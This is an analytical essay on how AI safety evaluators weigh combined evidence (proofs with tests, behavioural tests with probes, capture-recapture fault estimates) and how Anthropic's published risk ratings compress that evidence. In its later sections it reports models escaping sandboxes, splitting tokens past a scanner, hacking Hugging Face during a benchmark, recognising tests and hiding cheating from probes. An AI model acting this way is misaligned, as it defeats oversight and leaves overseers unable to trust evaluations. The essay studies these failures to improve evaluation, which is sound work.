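The link between the two doubts can make a large difference. In one calculation, Littlewood and Wright suppose that an expert is 80% sure of the specification and that the proof makes no mistakes if the specification is right. If she thinks the oracle would be right whenever the specification was wrong, her remaining doubt after both arguments is 0.02%. If she thinks the oracle would be wrong in all those cases, it is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

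They also found a case in which each argument supports the claim but adding one to the other lowers confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this case starts out almost certain that the specification is correct, but she also thinks that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification would be flawless. A successful proof therefore surprises her. A wrong specification would easily explain the proof, because any system would pass, so her doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. She also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, in which case the 10,006 tests show nothing.

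Littlewood and Wright accept that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts ever hold them. They couldn't find a case in which adding tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, and they suspect that their model rules it out. Still, the example shows that arguments don't always behave like backups in an engineered system, an analogy that had motivated this work. A system with a backup that can take over is always at least as reliable as either component. Bloomfield and Littlewood had looked to that kind of engineering for guidance about arguments in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

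Even with a single method, a perfect result can lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run of successes suggests that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is broken. Evaluators have the same reason to be wary of a perfect score, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the 100 honeypots.

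Companies have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studies one such argument, about the risk that a model will help with cyberattacks. It leaves to future research how confidence would change if several diverse arguments supported a single claim.

### Why agreement counts as evidence at all

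Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces trust in agreement between methods back to Aristotle. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it, and he explains the appeal with arithmetic. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has almost a 10% chance of failing somewhere. But if m independent routes lead to a conclusion and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. Two routes that each have a 10% chance of failing therefore have only a 1% chance of both failing, compared with almost 10% for the ten-step argument.

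Wimsatt describes four steps in analysing robustness: collecting independent methods, looking for what stays the same across them, finding out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explaining any disagreement. An evaluator who reports only that the test and the probe agree has stopped after the second step. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which occurs when people wrongly presume that their methods are independent.

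*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how biologists made this mistake with the mesosome. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in samples preserved in several ways, and apparently in living bacteria after special staining. Biochemists purified mesosomes and ran many tests on them. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact, and new ways of preserving bacteria helped change their minds.

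One might conclude that the methods just weren't different enough. Stegenga and Menon think the problem goes deeper. They distinguish methods that use different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are statistically independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. Only the second kind of independence guarantees that agreement adds support. If E₁ and E₂ are two results and H is the hypothesis, the guarantee comes from

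P(E₁, E₂ | H) / P(E₁, E₂ | not H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not H)].

Each ratio on the right measures how strongly one result favours H. If both are above 1, their product is larger than either. In the opening example, H is that the model is sound, and each pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Two independent passes favour soundness by 22.6 to 1. With d at 80%, the second ratio is only 0.95/0.80, and the product falls to 5.6 to 1.

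On Stegenga and Menon's argument, the great difference between a behavioural test and a probe isn't enough to justify multiplying their ratios. They show that methods with nothing material in common can jointly support a hypothesis *less* than one of them does alone, as in the last row of the first table. However, methods can safely share an assumption that everyone has good reason to accept. The test and the probe can both rely on the same computer arithmetic, for example, but sharing a definition of deception may do a lot of harm.

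Jonah Schupbach has proposed treating robustness as a kind of explanatory reasoning instead. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this account for agreement between scientific models. Evaluators can apply its basic idea by choosing a second method that can rule out another explanation of the first result. If a model may have passed because it recognised the test, a second set of questions in the same style is a poor choice. It is better to repeat the test while steering against the model's awareness of being tested, even though this method is also partly behavioural.

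### Checking that two methods measure the same thing

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more practical check for psychologists, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and calculate all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of *different* traits by the same method, since otherwise the scores may mostly reflect the method.

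Suppose evaluators measure how much 60 models withhold answers and how much they flatter users, using a behavioural test and a probe for each. The invented correlations are:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Withholding: test and probe | 0.6 |
| Flattery: test and probe | 0.5 |
| Withholding and flattery, both by test | 0.3 |
| Withholding and flattery, both by probe | 0.7 |
| Withholding by one method, flattery by the other | 0.2 |

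The two probes agree with each other more than either agrees with the test for its own trait. The first two rows alone would suggest that the probes work fairly well, but both may be responding partly to something else, such as an odd style of writing. The evaluators should find out what it is before counting a probe that detects nothing as a second clean result.

If the first two correlations in the matrix are low, one of the methods may be bad, or both may be good at measuring different things that go by the same name, like the criminal convictions and bad tempers in the debate about aggression. The correlations can't distinguish these possibilities. The matrix also requires models that differ from one another, because correlations can't be calculated if every model gets a clean result from every method.

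### Correlation and mechanism

So far this section has treated the second method as a repeat of the first, but evaluators may also want it because it answers a different question. The Russo-Williamson thesis, named after the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, holds that establishing a causal claim requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. The thesis is attractive because each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things may be correlated only because they share a cause, and a mechanism may have no overall effect because another mechanism cancels it out.

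Developers often want to make causal claims, for example that new training made a model honest. Higher honesty scores after the training are evidence of a correlation, but the training might have raised the scores by making the model better at recognising tests. Evidence about what changed inside the model would help distinguish between these explanations.

One objection to the thesis is that it demands too much, because a good randomised trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how. A defender could say that doctors need only some reason to believe that a mechanism exists, but a good trial already provides that, so the requirement seems to add nothing.

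This objection is weaker for AI models because a model, unlike a patient's body, may detect that it is being tested, which puts its honesty score in doubt. Developers could randomly assign copies of a model to two kinds of training and still learn only which kind produced better scores. They need evidence about the mechanism because they can't fully trust those scores. This reason is narrower than the one in the thesis, but more convincing.

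### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A clean run of tests limits how often a model can be failing. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a system must pass 4,602 tests in a row to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. This assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that every test result is judged correctly, and that the test inputs are typical of real use. On the same assumptions, 100 clean honeypots give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%, but a rate just below 3% would be terrible for a model with millions of users.

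The honeypot results put an upper limit on the estimated overall failure rate but don't show how many different faults remain. Ecologists use capture-recapture to solve a similar problem, estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more and see what share are marked.

Suppose one method finds 40 faults in a model, another finds 25, and 20 faults are on both lists. The first method found 20 of the second method's 25, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the faults, and it found 40, there must be 50:

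N = n₁n₂ / n₁₂ = (40 × 25) / 20 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each method found and n₁₂ is the number both found. Between them the methods found 40 + 25 − 20 = 45 different faults, so about five remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the total a standard error of about three.

The crucial assumption is that the second method is no more likely to find a fault if the first has found it. Easy faults break this assumption, because both methods find them. Suppose the model really has 90 faults, of which 20 are easy and 70 are hard:

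| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Found by the first method | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the second method | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Found by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives five unseen faults, but there are actually 45. The easy faults made the overlap large, which made the search look nearly complete.

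If the evaluators could sort the faults into easy and hard, they could apply the formula to each group separately. For the hard faults it gives 20 × 7 / 2 = 70, which is right. But this estimate depends on the two hard faults that both methods found. If both had found only one, the estimate would have been 140, and with three it would have been 47.

Faults that neither method can find are worse, because they don't change any of the numbers. If there were another 1,000 faults that only a secret password would trigger, the first method would still find 40 faults and the second 25, with 20 found by both. Capture-recapture therefore estimates only how many faults remain of the kinds that the methods can find.

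The formula can also give too high an estimate when the two methods are good at catching different faults, because their overlap will be small. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the behavioural test caught the 150 that erred openly and the probe caught the 150 that concealed a fault. No model was on both lists, so the formula divides by zero, even though the two methods together missed nothing.

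The overlap also depends on what counts as the same fault. Red-teamers might report that a model praises bad poems, while an interpretability team reports a feature for agreeing with the user. These could be one fault or two. If the evaluators match only 15 pairs instead of 20, the estimated total rises to 67. They have then found 50 different faults, so the estimated number unseen rises from five to 17.

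When both methods find no faults, n₁, n₂ and n₁₂ are all zero and the formula gives no answer. To interpret two clean results, evaluators need to know in advance how often the methods miss faults, which they can learn only from models with known faults.

### Could understanding a model rule out hidden faults?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks that behavioural testing can't settle whether a capable model is deceptive. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he argues that an evaluator testing for deception faces an opponent that is trying to escape detection, whereas a developer training a model never to become deceptive may not face one. He worries that behavioural tests will become the accepted standard for safety, leaving companies little reason to do more.

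Hubinger is less worried about tests of ability. A model that fakes incompetence has trouble keeping it up when evaluators fine-tune it on the task, because the training penalises every wrong answer. Such training doesn't push a model to stop pretending to be well-behaved, because the model already gives the rewarded answers.

He therefore proposes evaluating the developers, who would have to show that they understand what kind of model they have and why their training produced it. This requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. He would keep behavioural tests too, partly because red-teaming might find the first example of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

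He acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this kind of understanding, and he finds a flaw in each candidate. One is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model behaves as before. Someone could pass this test by claiming that every part of the model is relevant to everything. Another candidate is auditing games, which measure how good the investigators' tools are but don't establish that anyone understands a particular model.

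Asking developers to predict what a model will do in new situations seems more promising, but they could predict well by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either model. They also can't check their predictions in the cases that matter most. Hubinger alludes to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. A model that misbehaved only when it saw the number's factors would pass every test anyone could run today.

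In the comments, he adds that a standard should cover the worst case, because understanding that has been shown to hold only on average, over a narrow set of inputs, has the same weakness as a behavioural test. He also suggests asking developers to fix a fault only by removing training data, since this would require knowing what the model had learned from each part of the data.

Hubinger explicitly isn't asking for a standard based on interpretability, which he considers one of several possible routes to understanding. Others have hoped for more from it, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He has written that people can currently discover jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts to see which ones work. He thinks that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. That would be close to the completeness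 that behavioural tests can't provide.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks interpretability is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its evaluators want to hear, and that its internal processing seems much harder to fake. But he thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools also produce errors, and they may miss a concept that a model spreads across many neurons.

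Nanda's most important objection is that researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model may have overlooked it. He doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover. A third doubted that even 99.9% would be safe, because components that make sense individually might do something unexpected in combination.

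Nanda and Hubinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think behavioural tests are insufficient for a very capable deceptive model, and neither claims that present tools can show that such a model has no hidden faults. Hubinger hopes a standard would push companies to develop better tools. Nanda is pessimistic about getting high reliability from any method people are likely to develop soon, though he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

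Nanda still wants evaluators to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect methods. In a summary of an interview with him, Wiblin writes that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that is a miss rate of 19%, close to the 20% in the opening calculation. By December 2025, when Nanda gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to work it could test on current ones.

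He expects interpretability to be useful because its errors should be "de-correlated" from those of behavioural methods, which would make d low in the opening calculation. That is plausible for a model that lies fluently but can't disguise its activations, and much less plausible for a fault that no prompt in the evaluation triggers. The value of d depends on how often one method catches what another has missed, but the auditing experiments so far have mostly reported only how often each method succeeds.

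Some safety researchers avoid the problem by trying to establish what a model *can't* do. One of them commented on Nanda's post that their work usually assumes none of these ways of detecting deception will succeed. If a model can't disable its monitoring even after evaluators have fine-tuned it to try, its intentions matter much less. Evaluators can still be wrong about this, as they were about Oak, because they ran out of time to draw out its hidden hacking ability. Another hour of fine-tuning would have corrected that mistake, but nobody can say how many hours it would take to show that a model has no hidden goals.

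## What disappears between the raw results and the published verdict?

Developers release models without having proved them free of hidden faults, so someone has to judge whether the tests found enough to worry about. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, which is a long document describing the tests, and rates the risk that misalignment will cause a catastrophe. The rating is usually only a word or two. The data-processing inequality means it can't contain more information about the model than the evidence behind it, and it plainly contains much less. Readers can still try to find out which evidence mattered and how Anthropic weighed it.

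### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic changed its rating once between June and November 2026:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Low |
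| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Low |

*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the longer wording for Opus 5 from Anthropic. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, in the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, it repeated the rating in one sentence that mentions no findings or rule for weighing them and refers readers to a separate risk report.

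Opus 5.5 received a worse rating than Opus 5, although its test scores were better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios.

The contrast is even larger for the Mythos models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). A model could complete most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" and the risk from Mythos 5.2 "low". It published the sandbox figures in November, so it may not have had them when it rated Mythos 5 in June.

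This may be reasonable, because a score describes how a model behaved in a test, while the rating also depends on how much Anthropic trusts its tests and what damage a more capable model could do. But "low" could mean that Anthropic found some bad behaviour, or that it found very little and wasn't sure it had looked in the right places. The reader can't tell from the rating which is true, and the two call for different responses.

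### What the rating for Mythos 5.2 rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument for the rating into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely. Others concern misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and whether Anthropic would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. The argument runs from page 17 to the overall assessment on page 71.

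When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it described only what had changed in this argument. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found that the model was better at acting covertly, but not by enough to invalidate the first claim. The model's greater abilities also weakened supporting claims 3.4 and 4.4, and therefore claims 3 and 4. Anthropic kept the rating because it judged that the remaining arguments were enough to support its conclusions.

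In the August report, claim 3 has four supports. Three are experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and the details of how Anthropic trained the models in question. The fourth, claim 3.4, is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely *given Anthropic's alignment assessment*. The behavioural and interpretability results enter the argument through that assessment. Anthropic therefore relied less on its tests of the new model than a reader of the rating would probably assume.

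The August report also lists four limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Mythos 5.2 later proved more suspicious of tests than other recent Claude models, but the rating stayed the same. Anthropic may have been right to keep the rating, but the scale is too coarse to show a change of that size.

Readers also can't easily tell what would have changed the rating. thezvi describes Anthropic's way of assessing small increases in risk like this: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but he complains that nobody knows where the next threshold lies. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic didn't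 move the model into a higher risk category. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what kind of number would have been high enough.

Even with a numerical threshold, a yes-or-no answer can hide how close the call was. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its own research, and the company judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach it. thezvi points to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the statistical model behind this estimate, 32 gave 2 or more. "Not reached" fits the estimate of 1.88 but leaves out this uncertainty. The day after the release, in an update to a stock-market filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

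### What comparisons and outside tests can hide

Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". It argued in the Opus 5 card that the new model was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This saves a lot of work when a company releases a model every few weeks, but it makes the Opus 5 rating only as reliable as the Fable 5 rating, and a reader of the table can't see that connection.

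Comparisons between releases can also hide a gradual increase in risk. thezvi likes describing only what has changed, but fears that Anthropic will keep restating old arguments and dismissing each new difference as marginal. If the risk rose by 20% with every release, and each rise seemed too small to justify a new rating, the rating would stay the same even though the risk after ten releases was more than six times as high.

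The announcement of Opus 5.5 names two outside organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to test whether the model was capable of dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that its summary "does not attempt to assess" whether the model has particular alignment properties. Someone who read only the announcement could easily mistake METR's work for outside support for the misalignment rating.

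Even a long technical document can leave out important details. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after publication to clarify that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The correction is only a few words long, but it matters to anyone relying on the monitoring.

### Two summaries that left out the important part

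At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, said that his red team now rarely gets past all the safeguards of a leading commercial model, but often gets past every layer except one (FAR.AI, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). A summary of such a test would correctly report that the attacks failed, but it would leave out that one new technique against the remaining layer would defeat the whole system.

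Suppose two systems each have five layers. In the first, each layer independently stops 90% of attacks, so one attack in 100,000 gets through all five. In the second, four layers stop nothing and the fifth lets through one attack in 100,000. The two systems have the same overall failure rate. Now suppose someone finds a way to get past the fifth layer every time. One attack in 10,000 then gets through the first system, and every attack gets through the second. This difference was predictable from the red team's results for each layer, but not from the overall rate.

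OpenAI's case is different because the information was lost before anyone wrote a summary. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model had misbehaved in internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not revealed. The model broke out of sandboxes to achieve narrow goals and split up tokens to get them past a scanner. It also carried out series of actions that each looked harmless but together suggested misalignment.

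Suppose a scanner blocks any message containing a certain password. A model could split the password across two messages, and the scanner would pass both. Publishing the two results separately wouldn't help, because neither contains any sign of a problem. As with the fraud reports discussed earlier, the problem is visible only when the messages are combined. The evaluator has to score the whole sequence, or at least keep the messages so that someone else can.

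Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's alignment assessment, reports that staff ran about twelve assessments in parallel during a 24-hour testing period before Anthropic made the model available in its internal agentic tools. They found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Even a perfect summary of the results from those 24 hours could have missed it.

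### Should evaluators stop giving verdicts?

Some people conclude more broadly from cases like these that evaluation has a problem better tests alone can't fix. Many benchmark flaws, such as leaked answers, are flaws of execution that researchers can address with a harder or better-guarded benchmark. But even a perfect benchmark produces a score that doesn't show the conditions in which the model achieved it or the mechanism that produced it.

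The main example is another incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing a model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model broke out of its sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If it had obtained a perfect score this way, the score would have looked like a success. Readers would have needed to know what the model did to recognise the event as a serious security breach.

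On this view, AI evaluators should borrow from realist evaluation, an approach in which evaluators of social programmes ask which mechanism produced an outcome, for whom and in what circumstances. Evaluators of a job-training scheme, for example, might find that it helped people who lacked qualifications but did nothing for people who lacked childcare. A city deciding whether to copy the scheme would find that much more useful than just the share of trainees who found work.

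Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a rich description of its behaviour doesn't settle that. A company under commercial pressure can usually find something in a long description to justify what it already wanted to do. A verdict based on a threshold set in advance is harder to manipulate, and it also helps customers and regulators compare models.

Stephan Rabanser, a researcher at Princeton, pointed out at the Seoul workshop that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. He proposed assessing AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. Suppose one agent scores 95, 95, 95 and 40 on these, and another scores 81 on all four. Their averages are almost the same, but a rule requiring at least 70 on each would reject the first and accept the second. The rule still produces a verdict,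 but good results in one area can't make up for a dangerous result in another.

The reply therefore justifies reaching a verdict, but it gives no reason to publish the verdict alone. A company can announce a model's release and also publish enough of the evidence for others to check the decision.

### Publishing results one by one

The simplest improvement is for developers to publish the result of each question or scenario, along with the settings they used. In the sandbox test, for example, Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the 1,800 scenarios (about 56) and Opus 5.5 in 3.3% (about 59). If these were mostly the same scenarios, something about them reliably leads Claude models to escape, and Anthropic could study it. If they were different ones, the escapes may be closer to chance. The two percentages fit either explanation, but a reader with the individual results could check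 in minutes whether the scenarios were the same.

Individual results matter even more when evaluators use two methods. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each flag 10 of the same 100 transcripts. They may have flagged the same ten transcripts or twenty different ones. The overlap affects how much reassurance a second clean result provides, so evaluators need to publish both results for each transcript.

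Test settings matter because models with very different abilities can get similar scores. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Seoul. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, although people who used GPT-5.5 noticed a large improvement. The scores were close because the older model had thought for longer before answering, and the difference became clear when Brown plotted scores against thinking time. He also noted that the newest models keep improving past tens of millions of tokens of reasoning, so a model could look harmless in a test that allows little reasoning and be dangerous when used by someone willing to pay for more. He wants developers to test with several reasoning budgets and extrapolate.

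If developers publish everything, test questions can end up in the next model's training data. A model that has seen a scenario before may also recognise it more easily as a test. Developers could avoid much of this by publishing a code number, topic and result for each item while keeping the text private. Readers could then calculate overlaps and look for weak areas, but they couldn't judge whether a scenario was realistic or whether a grader had marked it correctly. An outside auditor with access to the full text could check a sample.

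### Joint displays

A complete file of individual results preserves a great deal, but few people will read it. Researchers who combine statistics with interviews can show how the two fit together in a joint display, a table that puts both kinds of finding about one topic in the same row, usually with another column for what they imply together. If a hospital's patients report high satisfaction in a survey but say in interviews that they're afraid to complain, the researchers might write in the last column that the survey scores are probably too high.

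The same format works for behavioural and internal findings about AI models:

| Model | Behaviour | Internal evidence | What they imply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals | The model is aware that these actions are transgressive | The model isn't simply ignorant of the rule, so stating it more clearly may not help |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No misaligned actions in 100 honeypots | Up to 9% misaligned when steered away from awareness of testing | Some of the good behaviour may depend on recognising tests |
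| Mythos 5.2 | Goes outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Links awareness of a test to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Nothing yet, because the two figures come from different tests |

Anthropic published both findings about Mythos 5 in one sentence of its system card's summary, which is better than separating them by a hundred pages. But the rating of "very low" doesn't show that the model knew it was doing something it shouldn't. Someone filling in the final column of the last row would notice that Anthropic could learn more by checking the sandbox scenarios themselves for signs that the model was aware it was being tested.

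Mistakes are also most likely in the final column, because it contains an interpretation. Internal evidence often depends on a label that someone has attached to a pattern of activations. In Seoul, Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire warned that calling a direction "deception" is no evidence that it does anything in the model. A joint display should therefore include the evidence for the label, such as an intervention that changed the model's behaviour, so that readers who disagree with the interpretation can see what it is based on.

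### Safety cases

A safety case connects the findings into an argument by dividing its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on specific evidence. The August risk report comes close to this form. Unlike a single overall score, its structure let Anthropic identify which claims Mythos 5.2 had weakened, and let thezvi tell his readers.

The structure also lets readers test whether a conclusion is really overdetermined. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Of its four supports, Anthropic says that two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 50%, and treats "unlikely" as an argument that would reduce this to 20% on its own and "somewhat unlikely" as one that would reduce it to 35%. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.54. If the four arguments are independent, she can multiply them:

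0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 = 0.018,

which is a probability of about 2%. Without claim 3.4, the support that relies on the alignment assessment, the probability is about 7%.

The figures are invented, but the calculation raises the questions of whether 7% would still count as "very unlikely" and whether the remaining arguments are independent of the one that weakened. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came partly from similar tests, so a blind spot in the tests would undermine that argument too. With only the two "somewhat unlikely" arguments left, the probability is 22%. The conclusion might therefore depend too heavily on one kind of test to be called "overdetermined".

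Safety cases would also be more informative if developers stated in advance what result would defeat each claim. Gleave proposed something similar in Seoul, that developers state safety properties beforehand and test the predictions. For claim 3.4, the result might be a rate of evaluation awareness above which Anthropic would no longer trust the alignment assessment. Stating that rate would answer thezvi's question of where the threshold lies and make it harder to dismiss ten small changes in a row.

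### An evidence table for the chemistry model

Evaluators can fit most of this information for a single finding into one short table. The chemistry model, for example, got 10 of 40 questions right. Its developer has to decide whether to give it more chemistry training or treat it as a model that withholds knowledge it has.

| Claim | Method | Conditions | Result | Conflict | Effect on the decision |
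|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the material | Behavioural test | 40 questions, plain prompt | 10 of 40 right | All three results below count against it | Don't order more chemistry training |
| The model knows the material | Red-teaming | One exam-marking prompt, found within 300 attempts | 36 of 40 right | Plain test | Don't rely on its low scores in other tests |
| The right answers are present in its activations | Probe | One layer; trained on other chemistry questions | Picks the right option for 34 of 40 | The model may not use this information | Supports the row above |
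| One feature contributes to the wrong answers | Internal intervention | Feature suppressed, plain prompt | 35 of 40 right | The change may work by a route the model doesn't normally use | Study the feature before removing it |
| The model withholds answers in other subjects | None | – | Not tested | – | Test before release |

A reader with only the average of 72% might have decided to train the model on more chemistry. The table shows that this would be pointless and that the model's low scores elsewhere, perhaps on tests of dangerous abilities, need rechecking. The last row may be the most valuable because it lists a test that nobody ran, which an average leaves out.

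The conditions column can change how one reads a result. Suppose the developer had penalised the model during training whenever a deception probe raised an alarm. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI reported in Seoul that increasing such a penalty mostly taught models to hide their cheating. Some models offered justifications for it, and others changed the activations that the probe was reading. At some settings the penalty did produce honest work, so the absence of an alarm after such training is still some evidence of honesty. But it is much weaker evidence than the absence of an alarm on a model that was never trained against a probe, even though the result itself would look the same.

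Tables like this take time to write and read. The person filling in the conflict column has to understand all the methods well enough to know when two results really disagree, and few people do. A system card with 100 claims and five rows per claim would have 500 rows, which would take more than eight hours to read at a minute a row. A developer would probably have to limit full tables to claims that could change its decision, and someone would have to choose those claims. Publishing the exact exam-marking prompt might also be unwise if the model were withholding something dangerous.

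The table also omits some of what the evaluators know. All four results come from the same forty questions, so an error in the answer key would affect every row, but the table doesn't point this out. It lists the prompt that worked but not the hundreds that failed. If the evaluator tried the probe on thirty layers and reported the best one, 34 out of 40 is less impressive than it looks. She could add the number of layers to the conditions column, but readers couldn't tell if she had left it out.
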